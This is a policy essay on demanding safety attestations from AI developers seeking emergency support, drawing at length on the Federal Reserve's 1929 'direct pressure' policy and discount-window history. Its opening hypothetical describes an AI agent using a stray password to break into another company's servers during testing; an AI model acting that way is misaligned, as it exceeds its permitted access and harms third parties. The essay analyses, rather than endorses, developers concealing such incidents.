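# Safety attestations as a condition of emergency support for AI developers, and the Federal Reserve's "direct pressure" of 1929

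## Emergency support, safety attestations and the question they raise

A safety attestation is a signed statement in which an officer of a company that develops AI systems vouches for some fact about their safety, such as that no serious incident has occurred or that the company has reported every incident it knows of. A government, a bank or a supplier could demand one before rescuing a developer that has run short of money or computing power. A developer that badly needs help might tell the truth to get it, lie, or go without. Most of the evidence on which of these to expect comes from banking, where the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has spent about a century working out what to ask of banks that want to borrow from it.

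A hypothetical AI developer has six weeks of cash left. Its largest investor has pulled out of a funding round, and its cloud provider will cut off its access to chips if it misses next month's bill. Four months ago, during an internal test, one of its AI agents (a model that carries out tasks on its own) found a stray password and used it to get into another company's servers. Engineers shut the agent down within hours and wrote a memo, but nobody sent the regulator the report that the law required. Now a public agency offers to guarantee a loan that would keep the developer running for a year. The loan papers include a statement for the chief executive to sign, saying that the company has had no serious incident in the past twelve months.

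A serious incident here is an event involving an AI system that meets the reporting threshold of the relevant law or agreement. Thresholds differ, so an event can count under one law but not another. This section assumes for now that the break-in counts.

The loan guarantee is one kind of emergency support, which covers money, guarantees, computing power or model access given to a firm that cannot get them in time on ordinary terms. Model access is permission to use another developer's AI model, usually over the internet. Companies can provide emergency support as well as governments. A cloud company that keeps supplying computing power on credit, for example, could ask the chief executive for the same safety attestation. Some people oppose any publicly funded support. The Revolving Door Project, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), urged Democrats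 to rule out public funds for the industry in advance, and Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urged policymakers to prepare to resist demands for a bailout.

### Why emergency lenders attach conditions

A lender of last resort is an institution, usually a central bank, that lends to sound firms when private lenders will not. *The Federal Reserve as a Lender of Last Resort* (Bordo, 2014) traces the phrase to Sir Francis Baring, who called the Bank of England the "dernier resort" in the crisis of 1793. In the United States, the Federal Reserve Banks fill this role largely through the discount window, where they lend directly to banks against collateral. *A History of the Fed's Discount Window*, by Fed vice chair Jefferson (2024), explains that the name comes from a teller's window where a bank in need of money once had to send somebody in person.

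That definition depends heavily on the word "sound". Jefferson distinguished illiquid banks, which own more than they owe but cannot pay what is due today, from insolvent banks, which owe more than they own. A short loan fixes only the first problem. Telling the two apart in a crisis can be extremely hard, and an illiquid bank that has to sell assets at fire-sale prices can become insolvent. An AI developer would probably be even harder to judge, because much of its value lies in a trained model and in staff who can leave, and a lender cannot look up a price for either over a weekend.

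Lenders attach conditions partly to get their money back, as with collateral, and partly to discourage recklessness. A firm that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Gorton and Metrick (2013), in *The Federal Reserve and Financial Regulation*, treat this as the main theme of the Fed's work as a regulator: a safety net changes how banks behave, so the government that provides it also supervises them and limits the risks they may take. A similar argument has come up over stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value. *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (2026) considers letting issuers borrow from the Fed in a run, but warns that if every firm had such access, budget constraints would soften across the economy, meaning that firms would spend expecting somebody else to cover their losses. Issuers that wanted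 direct access would have to accept bank-type regulation.

Gorton and Metrick point out that once a panic starts, the lender serves every member bank that wants to borrow and has eligible collateral, so screening and monitoring have to come first. The Fed's rules eventually moved in this direction. *History of Discount Window Stigma* (2015), by New York Fed economists in Liberty Street Economics, recounts that for decades a bank had to satisfy the Fed that it had a legitimate reason to borrow, and from 1973 that it had exhausted its private sources of funding. In 2003 the Fed dropped both requirements for financially strong banks and charged them an above-market rate instead. It could lend without questioning them because it restricted the window to banks whose strength it had already assessed.

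Demanding a safety attestation from a developer with six weeks of cash is screening during the panic. It serves a lender's ordinary purposes to some extent. An unreported break-in is a hidden liability that could end in a fine, a lawsuit or the withdrawal of a product, and a rule that only firms with clean records get rescued would give every developer one more reason to avoid incidents. But the people who would want such a condition mostly care about finding out what happened and protecting those outside the deal. While the developer is short of cash, the agency has leverage over it that the regulator may never have again, but there is no time for an inspection, so the agency asks for a signed attestation instead.

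### What the officer signs

An attestation is a signed statement of fact that support depends on and that the signer can be held liable for. Existing rescue programmes use them. One example is the U.S. Treasury's *Form of ECIP Interim Final Rule Certification*, from a programme that provides emergency capital to community lenders. A senior executive states on the form that the recipient has complied since the closing date with listed rules on executive pay, severance, luxury spending and payments to shareholders. The executive also acknowledges the consequences of knowingly and willfully making a false statement.

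A false safety attestation can be a crime. The U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 1014* (2025) applies to anyone who "knowingly makes any false statement or report" to influence one of a list of lenders and agencies, including a Federal Reserve bank. The list does not cover every possible rescuer, so contract and general fraud law would apply to a lie told to a cloud company. Because the statute requires knowledge, an officer who has no idea what happened is in a much safer position than one who has read a memo about it.

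In the stablecoin business, "attestation" usually means a periodic report on an issuer's reserves by an outside accountant. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Bridge Cross-Domain Transparency in Stablecoins* (2025) describes monthly reports by the accounting firm Grant Thornton for the token USDC. Such a report is closer to an audit, in which an outsider examines evidence and states what it supports. In the opening case, the attestation comes from the company's own chief executive, and the agency has only the chief executive's word.

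Two other common conditions also differ from an attestation. One is a promise about future conduct, such as having outside testers check every new model, which the developer could make sincerely while ignoring the memo. The other is a limit on the use of funds, such as allowing spending on chips but not on dividends, which the developer could honour without mentioning the break-in. Only a statement about the past forces the chief executive to do something about the memo.

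Such a statement can take two forms, and most of what follows depends on the difference:

- Under a clean-record condition, the officer attests that no serious incident has occurred.
- Under a disclosure condition, the officer attests that the company has reported every serious incident it knows of.

The page in the opening case is a clean-record condition. The chief executive could not truthfully sign it even if the company reported the break-in tomorrow. Under a disclosure condition, the company could file the overdue report and sign the same day. But the drafters need to define "reported" carefully. If it means "reported on time", this company has already missed its chance, and the disclosure condition has the same effect on it as a clean-record condition.

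US banking rules already contain something close to a clean-record condition. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires applicants to the Federal Home Loan Banks, which are regional lenders to mortgage institutions, to certify two things, among others. The first is that neither the applicant nor its directors or senior officers have faced proceedings reflecting on creditworthiness, business judgment or "moral turpitude" since the last examination. The second is that there are no *known* potential liabilities significant to the business. A lender can check most of the first against court and agency records, but the second depends on what the applicant knows. So does a safety attestation when an incident is recorded only in an engineer's memo.

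### Five ways to respond

The developer in the opening case has roughly five options.

- It can disclose: report the break-in to the regulator and tell the agency, accepting that a clean-record condition may then cost it the guarantee.
- It can conceal, by withholding an incident it knows about. Signing the false page is the most blatant way to do this, but a company that signs nothing and keeps quiet is concealing too.
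- It can avoid the condition by not applying, so that nobody makes an attestation at all.
- It can remain deliberately ignorant, which means not investigating so that the officer can truthfully deny knowing of an incident. The memo makes this impossible for the break-in itself. But suppose the engineers suspect that the same password opened servers at two more companies. Nobody has checked the logs, and the lawyers may prefer to leave it that way until the loan closes.
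- It can reclassify the event. Somebody rereads the memo, notes that the agent copied no customer data, and concludes that the break-in never met the threshold.

Reclassification is the hardest of these for outsiders to judge, because it is sometimes correct. Reporting thresholds call for judgment, and two honest lawyers could disagree about whether a developer must report an agent that entered a server and took nothing. But the developer now has a financial incentive to decide that the incident falls below the threshold, because that answer brings a year of funding.

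A company can also combine responses. A developer that neither applies to the agency nor tells the regulator about the break-in is both avoiding and concealing. Another might report the break-in but still not apply, because it wants to hide its need for money. A developer with no incident might refuse to sign because its officers worry about how a prosecutor would later interpret the word "serious".

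Avoidance and concealment do different kinds of damage, as the opening case shows. If the chief executive signs, the developer survives with public backing, but the agency believes something false and the other company still does not know that its servers are open. The agency has also made the incident harder to discover, because the developer now has to keep the memo hidden for good. Before the signature, the developer had only failed to file a report, but now the chief executive may have committed a crime.

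If the developer does not apply, nobody has lied to the agency, but the support does no good. The developer has to find the money elsewhere, perhaps by laying off the people who monitor its models or by selling the models to whoever will pay quickly. Much of the resulting harm can fall on outsiders. Gorton, Laarits and Muir (2024), in *1930*, argue that banks in the first year of the Great Depression cut back their lending instead of going to the discount window, and that this hurt industry. The developer's decision not to apply does further harm because the break-in goes unreported in this case too.

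The obvious remedies work against each other. Heavier penalties for a false signature should reduce false signatures, but some of the developers they deter will stay away rather than admit the truth. More generous support should bring those developers back, but it also raises the reward for lying. A count of false attestations alone could therefore make a condition look successful when it had only discouraged developers from seeking support.

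Not all avoidance of emergency support comes from the attestation. Banks have long feared stigma, the loss a firm suffers because others read its request for support as a sign of weakness. *Discount Window Stigma* (Armantier, 2014) showed that banks were willing to pay large premiums to borrow elsewhere during the last financial crisis, when the Fed had already been running its "no questions asked" facility for several years. *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2025) describes a lack of borrowing that has lasted for decades despite repeated reforms. If strong banks stayed away when nobody asked them to explain themselves, some developers would presumably stay away even without an attestation. Blaming the attestation therefore requires evidence that more developers stayed away because of it.

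### Financial distress and safety emergencies

So far the developer has been short of money because an investor left, not because of the earlier break-in. In this kind of financial distress, the agency learns nothing about the break-in from the request for help. The developer can keep the break-in separate from its request as long as nobody discloses it.

In a safety emergency, by contrast, the request for help may itself reveal the incident. Suppose the agent is still loose on the other company's servers. The developer needs extra computing power to trace it, and access to a rival's stronger model to search the code the agent has altered. The developer has to explain why it needs them. To conceal the incident, it must either not ask or invent a reason that the supplier will believe.

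A clean-record condition makes no sense here, because the firms that need help are by definition the ones that cannot sign the attestation. A disclosure condition could work, provided the developer can make its report and its request in the same call. Even then, any delay while lawyers settle the wording would be harmful, as it would not be for a company with six weeks of cash.

Real cases may well involve both safety and financial trouble. A developer that takes a dangerous product offline loses the revenue from it and could be in financial distress within a month. It may then apply to an agency that deals only with money and truthfully describe the problem as a fall in sales. Anyone writing a condition for supporting developers in financial distress has to expect some applicants like this.

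### The analogy with 1929

In February 1929 the Federal Reserve Board (1929) told its Reserve Banks that member banks had no reasonable claim to borrow for making or maintaining speculative loans. In the popular account of what followed, banks chose to fail rather than affirm that they had made no such loans. By analogy, an AI developer that had to affirm its safety before receiving emergency support would forgo the support and fail, and the public would not learn the truth about its incidents.

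Under its policy of direct pressure, the Fed tried to curb speculative lending by discouraging certain borrowers instead of raising its interest rate. The popular version adds three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the Fed asked banks to affirm something, that banks stopped borrowing because of what it asked, and that some of them failed as a result. The first claim doesn't follow from the policy itself, because the Fed could restrict the purpose of a loan without requiring a signed statement. Banks could also have become afraid to borrow without being asked to sign anything, and in that case 1929 would be a precedent for stigma and much weaker evidence about attestations.

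## What the Federal Reserve asked of banks in February 1929

Whether the Fed asked banks to affirm anything is the easiest part of the popular account to check, because the Federal Reserve Board published what it wrote. The Board, in Washington, oversaw twelve regional Reserve Banks, which lent to the commercial banks that had joined the system, known as member banks. The Board addressed its letter of 2 February 1929 to the Reserve Banks, then quoted it in a public statement dated 6 February, which is presumably where most bankers first read it.

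### The letter and the statement

The Federal Reserve Board reproduced both texts in a reply to the Senate on 26 February. The Board began the letter by noting that interest rates, which usually eased after New Year, were firming in 1929. The Reserve Banks were to watch the market closely so that trade and industry suffered no avoidable harm. The Board's main worry was the "extraordinary absorption of funds in speculative security loans", meaning loans to people buying stocks. It feared that more of these loans would push up interest rates for ordinary businesses. It wrote that the system had ample resources for commerce as long as the Reserve Banks guarded against "seepage" into uses that the Federal Reserve Act did not provide for.

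The Board then stated that a member bank "is not within its reasonable claims for rediscount facilities" when it borrows to make or maintain speculative loans. The popular account is based on this sentence. In a rediscount, a bank gets cash from its Reserve Bank by passing on a customer's IOU that it already holds. The Board ended by saying that it had no wish to interfere with lending that did not involve the Reserve Banks, but that it had a "grave responsibility" wherever there was evidence that member banks were maintaining speculative loans with Reserve credit.

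The Federal Reserve Board's request was vaguer than its reputation suggests. The Board did not define a speculative loan, order any Reserve Bank to turn a borrower away, set a penalty or explain where the evidence would come from.

Because the letter also covered "maintaining" speculative loans, a bank that had made no new stock loans for months could still go against it by borrowing from the Fed when it could have called in old ones. At least one Board member, Charles Hamlin, already held a similar view. During an earlier bout of speculation, in October 1925, he wrote in *Memoranda Concerning The Federal Research Board* that the Fed should press banks to raise the money they needed by calling in speculative loans instead of rediscounting.

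The public statement added that the country had lost some $500 million of gold and that the cost of commercial credit had risen by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. In a second disclaimer, the Board said it did not claim the right to act as "an arbiter of security speculation or values". But it said it had a duty to keep Reserve credit available for commerce, which for the moment meant restraining the use of this credit, "either directly or indirectly", to feed the growth of speculative loans. The word "indirectly" has the same effect as "maintaining", since almost any borrowing by a bank indirectly supports everything else the bank owns.

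The economist Irving Fisher, in *The stock market crash*, called the warning "in a sense, epoch-making", because the Board was asserting for the first time its authority to manage the system's credit in the interests of commerce. But Hamlin's diary for October 1925 records that the New York Reserve Bank was already using "direct action" to get its member banks to cut their stock exchange loans, and that Philadelphia was doing the same. The 1929 effort differed largely in that the Board applied the pressure publicly and to the whole country.

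Others soon described the policy in stronger terms than the Board had used. On 11 February the Senate passed a resolution asking for help with legislation against "illegitimate and harmful speculation", and the Board replied that it had written about credit conditions and had not set out to judge speculation. The Federal Advisory Council, a group of bankers who advised the Board, approved of the Board "instructing" the Reserve Banks to prevent the diversion of funds as far as possible. The Board quoted that description to the Senate without correcting it. On 15 February the Council also suggested that each Reserve Bank ask all its member banks directly to cooperate, so the Reserve Banks had probably not all done so by then. The Council did not propose that banks certify anything.

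### The search for an attestation

The Fed did not ask banks to sign or affirm anything in either text. It could still have demanded assurances in some other way, so how banks applied for loans and how people later described the policy are also relevant.

The nearest thing to an attestation was a routine certificate. Hamlin's *Scrap Book — Volume 199* contains a December 1929 staff summary of the rules on "eligible paper", the IOUs that Reserve Banks could accept. A member bank that applied for a rediscount had to certify that it believed the paper was eligible. Eligible paper had to arise from farming, industry or trade. Paper did not qualify if the customer had used the money for purely speculative investments or for carrying stocks, so the certificate covered speculation, at least implicitly.

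But the certificate covered only the note being rediscounted. A bank offering a cotton merchant's 90-day note would certify its belief that the note met the rules, which it could do truthfully while holding $50 million of loans to stockbrokers. The requirement also came from standing regulations that were older than the letter. Many loans from the Fed didn't involve rediscounting. According to the summary, banks had in recent years made more use of a different method, borrowing for 15 days on their own notes, with government bonds or eligible paper as security. The summary lists no certificate for these notes. Somebody who half-remembered the eligibility certificate could have turned it into the popular story, though there is no evidence that anybody did.

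Oral assurances are harder to rule out. Gorton and colleagues quote a 1926 handbook on how the Fed had tried to limit borrowing earlier in the decade. Officials met with individual banks to find out why they were borrowing so heavily, and asked them to cut back if necessary. A banker in such a meeting had to give some reason, and an obvious one was that the money was not for the stock market. Gorton and Metrick (2013), in *The Federal Reserve and Panic Prevention*, add that the Fed may have discouraged borrowing through an implicit threat to examine borrowers more often and more intensively. These methods could well have made bankers uncomfortable, but they did not involve a signed statement.

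The Federal Reserve Board could also monitor borrowers without relying on their own statements. In April 1929 it sent the Reserve Banks a new form for reporting member banks that had been in debt to them for at least four-fifths of the quarter, or 73 days. The form recorded each bank's capital and surplus, its average daily borrowings and the number of days it had been in debt over the last four quarters. A Reserve Bank could get most of this from its own books. The data showed how much a bank depended on the Fed but would not have shown what it did with the money.

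Later accounts don't mention an attestation either. In *Stock Market Crash of 1929*, a history published by the Federal Reserve, Richardson, Komai and colleagues write that the Board asked Reserve Banks to deny credit to member banks that lent to stock speculators. This goes further than the letter, which concerned why a bank was borrowing, not whether it lent to speculators. But it is still an instruction to the Reserve Banks and doesn't require member banks to declare anything. In 1929, Time's *Federal Reserve v. Speculation* reported that the Board had scared Wall Street into selling "without taking any radical measures".

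Indirect evidence from 1932 also suggests that banks had not been signing statements about their speculative loans in 1929. Hamlin, who was arguing that the Reserve Banks needed stronger powers, proposed letting them call on member banks for reports about their loans and investments. He would have had little reason to ask for this if banks had already signed such statements, and he would surely have mentioned the statements as a precedent.

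None of these sources records a written assurance about speculative loans as a condition of borrowing. One of the twelve Reserve Banks could have demanded one from a particular borrower on its own initiative. A record of it would most likely be in that bank's correspondence, or perhaps in the Federal Reserve Board's *Record of Proceedings of Conference of Counsel of All Federal Reserve Banks* (1929), from a meeting of the system's lawyers that April. Unless someone finds such a record, the claim that banks had to affirm they had made no speculative loans has no support.

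### New York's case for a higher rate

In a draft passage for its annual report, preserved in Hamlin's *Scrap Book — Volume 201*, the Board explained why it had not wanted to raise interest rates. During 1928 the Fed had sold government securities, which drains money from the banking system, and had raised its discount rate (the rate it charged banks) from 3.5 to 5 percent. Speculative lending kept growing anyway. By January 1929 the Fed had few securities left to sell, so the obvious next step was another rate increase. But that would also have raised costs for farmers and manufacturers, whose borrowing did not worry the Board.

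The Federal Reserve Bank of New York thought this would not work. Its directors voted unanimously on 14 February to raise its rate. According to Richardson and colleagues, the bank repeatedly asked the Board to approve an increase during 1929, and the Board turned down several of the requests. George Harrison, the bank's governor, argued for an increase in a letter to the Board of 9 April, quoted in Hamlin's *Proposed Substitute for Section 3 of the Glass Bill* (1932). Harrison wrote that most of the recent growth in credit for buying securities had come from banks lending directly to their own customers, and that a higher rate would directly affect this lending. A bank that paid more for its money would presumably charge those customers more, and nobody would have to work out which of them were speculating.

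Harrison's predecessor, Benjamin Strong, had objected to direct action itself. According to Hamlin's diary, Strong told the Board in October 1925 that direct action could not succeed unless the Reserve Banks refused to rediscount for any bank with loans on Wall Street and treated speculation in real estate and everything else the same way. That would mean rationing credit, which Strong thought would be disastrous.

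Hamlin sided with the Board, and his 1932 memo defends a policy he had helped to make, but it contains a decent argument against a rate rise. People who expect stocks to go up by a fifth in a few months will hardly notice another percentage point of interest, while a farmer with thin margins will. A rate high enough to stop the speculators would have frightened everybody, and Hamlin thought it would have brought on the crash in May or June instead of October. A smaller increase would have hurt businesses that, as Harrison himself had told the Board, were already suffering under existing rates.

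Much of the money in the stock market did not come from banks, which was a problem for both sides. Companies and wealthy individuals also lent to stockbrokers, with a bank only arranging the loan. Contemporaries called these loans "for others". A staff memo in Hamlin's scrapbook shows that brokers' loans placed by the large New York banks grew by $1,520 million during 1928, to $5,330 million, and that lenders other than banks supplied $1,238 million of the increase. Because these lenders did not borrow from the Fed, it could not warn them against using the discount window, and a higher discount rate would have affected them only through its influence on other interest rates.

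In August the Board gave in, and New York's rate rose to 6 percent. Neither side clearly won the argument, because stock prices rose for a few more weeks and then collapsed after the Fed had tried both methods. The general dispute continued after the crash. *Arguments in the Negative*, written for a U.S. Chamber of Commerce referendum in early 1930, argued that the Reserve System should ensure a proper volume of sound credit but should not direct how it was used.

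### Whether a Reserve Bank could refuse a loan

Direct pressure worked mainly as a warning, and it was unclear how far the Reserve Banks could go if a bank ignored it. The Federal Reserve Act limited the collateral they could accept. Richardson and colleagues quote its ban on paper "issued or drawn for the purpose of carrying or trading in stocks", with an exception for government bonds. But a bank with many stock loans could still borrow against other paper. Hamlin conceded that nothing in the Act stopped a bank from reasonably using rediscounts to build up its reserves, even if it needed them partly because of non-commercial loans.

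The law did not oblige a Reserve Bank to lend against all eligible paper, either. The staff summary of December 1929 distinguishes eligibility from acceptability, noting that a Reserve Bank could turn down eligible paper as a poor credit risk and had to show "due regard" for the claims of its other member banks. This at least suggests that it had some discretion. The system's lawyers had gone further, advising that Reserve Banks could suspend a member bank that abused the window. Hamlin wanted Congress to state this power explicitly to remove any doubt.

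When a Senate subcommittee on banking held hearings in early 1931, the New York Reserve Bank denied that it had the power to examine its members' lending practices, especially loans to customers, except possibly where one bank was out of line with others of its class. But in his own evidence on 20 January, Harrison objected mainly on practical grounds. He agreed with the chairman that the Reserve Banks had complete authority to refuse to lend, and said he had given the same opinion years earlier as the Board's lawyer, though he noted that many people questioned it.

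### Harrison's 10 million dollar shortfall

Member banks had to keep reserves, roughly a minimum balance in proportion to their deposits. Harrison asked the senators to picture a bank that is $10 million short at the end of the day. The bank brings eligible paper to the Reserve Bank and asks for $10 million. It is borrowing to cover an existing shortfall, not to make any particular loan.

For example, a bank might start the day with exactly the reserves it needs, make $8 million in new loans to manufacturers and $6 million in new loans to stockbrokers, pay out $7 million to depositors, and collect $11 million from old borrowers. It would then be $10 million short, ignoring the small fall in the reserves it must hold. The bank could truthfully say that the manufacturers and depositors took $15 million, which is more than it wants to borrow. The Reserve Bank could reply, just as truthfully,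 that without the loans to brokers it would need only $4 million. There is no fact about which dollars went where that would settle whether the bank is borrowing to fund the brokers. The collateral doesn't settle it either, because the bank can pledge any eligible notes from its vault.

Refusing the loan would not undo the speculative lending either. Harrison explained that the bank would end the day below its legal minimum for reserves and pay a penalty at a rate above the discount rate. In effect it would still borrow the $10 million, "by having a shortage in their reserves". He did not think forcing a bank into deficiency was a sound way to correct its management.

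A signed assurance would have had the same problem. An officer of Harrison's bank could have attested that none of the $10 million was for speculative loans, but no auditor could have proved it true or false. A cautious officer might well have refused to sign, even at a bank with few stock loans, because a prosecutor could later have used the other method of calculation.

The Fed could have avoided the tracing problem by asking what a bank owned instead of why it was borrowing. Strong had seen in 1925 that direct action needed a rule of this kind. A statement that a bank had no stock loans outstanding would have been easy to check, but the large New York banks could hardly have made it truthfully. According to figures in Hamlin's papers, the city's reporting member banks had $2,857 million of loans secured by stocks and bonds on 6 February 1929, the date of the public statement, including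 $1,116 million to brokers and dealers. A strict rule would have barred the main banks in the country's financial centre from the discount window.

Congress later considered a similar rule. Hamlin thought that Section 3 of a banking bill sponsored by Senator Carter Glass, read literally, would have barred a member bank from rediscounting if it had a single loan outstanding on stock exchange collateral. He believed that the economist H. Parker Willis had drafted the section, and he enjoyed quoting Willis against it. In the *New York World* of 17 February 1929, Willis had warned that refusing further credit to banks that lent in the stock market would merely bring on a crash.

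Hamlin's own answer was to judge a bank by how much speculative lending it did. He accepted that some was normal and asked whether the bank's use of the Fed to support it was reasonable or undue. This avoids the tracing problem fairly well, because a supervisor can see from a bank's accounts that its stock loans and its debt to the Fed have both been growing for months, without linking a particular stock loan to a particular loan from the Fed. Harrison seems to have had a similar test in mind, since the "recalcitrant" bank that worried him was one that demanded a growing share of the Reserve Bank's assets in loans. The drawback of this approach is that somebody has to decide what counts as "undue", and a bank cannot be sure of the answer before it borrows.

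### Writing a power of suspension into law

By 1932 Hamlin was confident enough in this test to base a draft statute on it. His memo of 10 February proposed replacing two sections of the Glass bill. Under his draft, the Board could make regulations defining the proper use of Reserve credit. Each Reserve Bank would have to keep informed about its members' loan and investment policies, and could call on them for reports. Its chairman would report any undue or excessive use of Reserve credit in connection with a member's loans, whether speculative, commercial or for real estate. The Reserve Bank could then, after due warning, suspend the member from using the system's privileges. If it failed to act, the Board could do so itself if at least five members voted for it.

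Hamlin thought that such an express power would have made direct pressure far more effective in 1929. In February 1931 the Federal Advisory Council had unanimously called for Reserve Banks to be required to know the quality of their members' loans. Owen Young, the deputy chairman of the New York Reserve Bank, had told the senators that the system should be able to examine and discipline its members, and to refuse even eligible paper from a bank whose practices put depositors at unreasonable risk. He would have let the bank appeal to the Board, and the Board expel a bank that persisted. The Senate Committee on Banking and Currency's *Operation of the National and Federal Reserve Banking Systems* (1932), a record of hearings held that March, contains a bill whose declared purposes also included preventing the "undue diversion of funds into speculative operations."

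All of these schemes relied on supervisors to find out what a bank was doing. A bank might have to file reports, but its access to credit would depend on the Reserve Bank's judgment of its conduct over time, with a warning before any penalty. This is very different from asking a bank that is $10 million short at the close of business to sign a statement before it can borrow.

Harrison had already identified the main danger in January 1931. The system could expel a member bank, but expulsion was public, and the news alone would "precipitate the very thing you want to avoid - closing the bank". Depositors who heard that the Fed had expelled a bank would rush to withdraw their money, whatever the state of its loans. So Harrison wanted a lesser penalty, a temporary suspension from some or all privileges, and above all he wanted it done without publicity.

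This probably could not have stayed secret for long. A suspended bank that ran short of reserves would have had to borrow from other banks, which would have wondered why it had not gone to the Fed. Hamlin's draft included the warning but no provision for secrecy. In the testimony that Hamlin quotes, the only method Harrison offered was to handle the matter "with such dexterity" that the undesirable consequences would not follow.

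## Why banks stopped borrowing, 1929 to 1933

Hamlin believed that direct pressure had worked, and he gave figures to prove it in a memo of February 1932. Between 7 February 1929, the day after the Board's public statement, and about 1 June, total Reserve credit (the money the Reserve Banks had put into the banking system) fell by $193 million. Brokers' loans fell by $649 million, but loans banks made directly to their customers against stocks and bonds rose by $296 million, from $4,971 million to $5,267 million. Hamlin put the combined fall in security loans at about $361 million. His own figures add up to $353 million, but the difference is too small to affect his argument.

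The rise in customers' loans is a bigger problem for Hamlin. He said that customers who kept a good balance and offered good security could normally borrow as much as they wanted for speculation if they paid the bank's rate. A speculator who found brokers' credit scarce could therefore borrow from a bank instead. The increase in customers' loans offset almost half of the fall in brokers' loans, and at least some of it probably financed the same speculation. Hamlin admitted that the result would have been far better if banks had restrained both.

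The $193 million fall is also weaker evidence about borrowing than it looks, because the Reserve Banks put money into the system by buying securities as well as by lending. Hamlin did not say how much of the fall came from lending and how much from securities. He added that "discounts of paper, largely commercial" had risen by $444 million. He most likely meant that banks had lent that much more to businesses, which would support his case. But if he meant that banks had rediscounted that much more paper at the Reserve Banks, they were borrowing more while they were supposedly afraid to borrow.

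The only direct evidence that banks were afraid to borrow is a single remark. Hamlin wrote that about 1 June the New York Reserve Bank told the Board that banks needed credit for commercial purposes but "were afraid to borrow", and begged it to consider easier money. New York had a motive to exaggerate because it had opposed direct pressure from the start, and Hamlin was writing almost three years later. But he was on the other side of the argument and still accepted the remark as true. The remark is also plausible, because a bank with stock loans on its books could not show that it was borrowing for commerce.

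### Whether direct pressure worked

Hamlin treated the banks' fear as evidence that direct pressure had worked. He also pointed out that the New York Reserve Bank's earning assets (its loans and securities) had fallen steadily while its reserve ratio, roughly its gold relative to what it owed, had risen. Bankers would ordinarily take this as a sign that the discount rate could come down, yet New York had been asking to raise it. He thought direct pressure went very far towards stopping Reserve credit from being used for speculation, and that it might have made the October crash much milder if companies and wealthy individuals had not made "loans for others" to brokers.

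The monetary historian Lester Chandler, whom Gorton and Metrick quote, called the whole attempt a failure. He argued that loans on securities kept rising until just before the crash, which is compatible with Hamlin's figures, though those stop in June. He also argued that the policy restricted every kind of credit for all borrowers. Fisher made a related complaint in *The stock market crash* that the Board had wavered through the spring and summer while trying to isolate one part of the money market. He thought business could have withstood a higher discount rate.

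Hamlin and Chandler largely agreed, though, that banks avoided the discount window. Both accepted that the policy had discouraged commercial borrowing, which the Board never meant to stop.

It is harder to say how long this lasted. Harrison later claimed that direct pressure had made banks less willing to borrow in the early 1930s. Chandler called the claim plausible but would not vouch for it, and Harrison had an interest in blaming a policy he had opposed.

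### Borrowing after the crash

The New York Reserve Bank got the city's banks to borrow in October, whatever they had feared in June. Friedman and Schwartz (1965), in *Development of Monetary Policy*, recount that when the stock market crashed, the Reserve Bank bought $160 million of government securities and encouraged the city's banks to discount freely. Bordo and Wheelock (2011), in *The Promise and Performance of the Federal Reserve*, add that the Reserve Bank lent liberally so that member banks could take on stock exchange loans. The February letter had discouraged this kind of borrowing, but now one Board member, Adolph Miller, objected to the securities purchases, arguing that New York should have forced banks to borrow at the discount window instead.

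At least in New York, then, encouragement from the Reserve Bank seems to have overcome the fear within days. Borrowing fell again in 1930 but rose steeply in later panics, as these figures from Bordo and Wheelock show.

| Date | Discount window loans ($ million) |
|---|---|
| January 1930 | 500 |
| April 1930 | 231 |
| July 1930 | 226 |
| 16 September 1931 | 263 |
| 30 December 1931 | 1,024 |
| 8 February 1933 | 253 |
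| 15 March 1933 | 1,414 |

Britain left the gold standard on 21 September 1931, and people began withdrawing gold and currency from American banks in case the United States did the same. The Reserve Banks raised their rates, but banks' borrowing from them still almost quadrupled by the end of December. Borrowing rose more than fivefold in five weeks during the panic of 1933. So banks "stopped borrowing" mainly in 1930 and the first eight months of 1931, and some borrowing continued even then.

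The fall in borrowing in 1930 was partly due to the Fed's purchases of securities after the crash, which gave banks cash to repay their loans, and to the recession, which reduced businesses' demand for credit. Fed officials thought these causes explained the whole fall. They took low borrowing as a sign that banks had all the money they needed, and the governor of the Minneapolis Reserve Bank complained in January 1930 that money was getting almost "sloppy". New York's proposals for further easing met repeated resistance.

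If many banks were avoiding Fed loans out of fear, the Fed mistook their reluctance for a lack of need and supplied less money as a result. A public agency could make the same mistake if it judged AI developers' need for support by counting applications.

### What banks did instead of borrowing

A bank that needs cash but will not borrow can stop making loans and wait for existing ones to be repaid. American banks did this on a large scale. The 2019 working-paper version of *1930*, by Gorton and colleagues, shows that total bank loans fell by 15.5 percent between 1929 and 1931, from $41.9 billion to $35.4 billion. Deposits fell by only 1.9 percent, so withdrawals did not force a contraction this large. Banks also increased their holdings of Treasury securities by about a fifth. Much larger withdrawals came in the next two years, when deposits fell by 27 percent.

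To estimate what the cutback did to industry, Gorton and colleagues used 387 observations, each covering one manufacturing industry in one state. They worked out how far each industry depended on outside money by taking firms' capital spending, subtracting the previous year's cash flow from operations, and dividing the result by capital spending. They converted this into a score from 1 to 10. Then they estimated

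$$\Delta Y_{i,s} = \alpha_i + \beta_s + \gamma\,(D_i \times \Delta B_s) + \varepsilon_{i,s}$$

where $\Delta Y_{i,s}$ is the change in wages, output or employment in industry $i$ and state $s$, $D_i$ is the industry's dependence score, and $\Delta B_s$ is the change in bank loans in the state. The terms $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_s$ remove anything that hit an industry in every state or a state in every industry. What remains, $\gamma$, measures whether industries that needed outside money shrank more in states where banks cut back more. They did, by all three measures.

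The estimates imply very large losses. For total wages, $\gamma$ is 0.568. An industry with the median score of 5, facing the national fall in loans, would lose 0.568 × 5 × 15.5, or about 44 percent of its total wages. The same calculation gives losses of 34 percent for employment and 27 percent for the value of output.

I would not put much weight on the exact size of these numbers.

When Gorton and colleagues use the change in deposits instead of loans, the implied losses drop to about 5 or 6 percent, compared with an actual fall in industrial production of 20.8 percent in 1930. The method is much better at showing which industries fell furthest than at estimating a national total, which they extrapolate. The finding that bank cutbacks substantially harmed firms that needed credit still holds.

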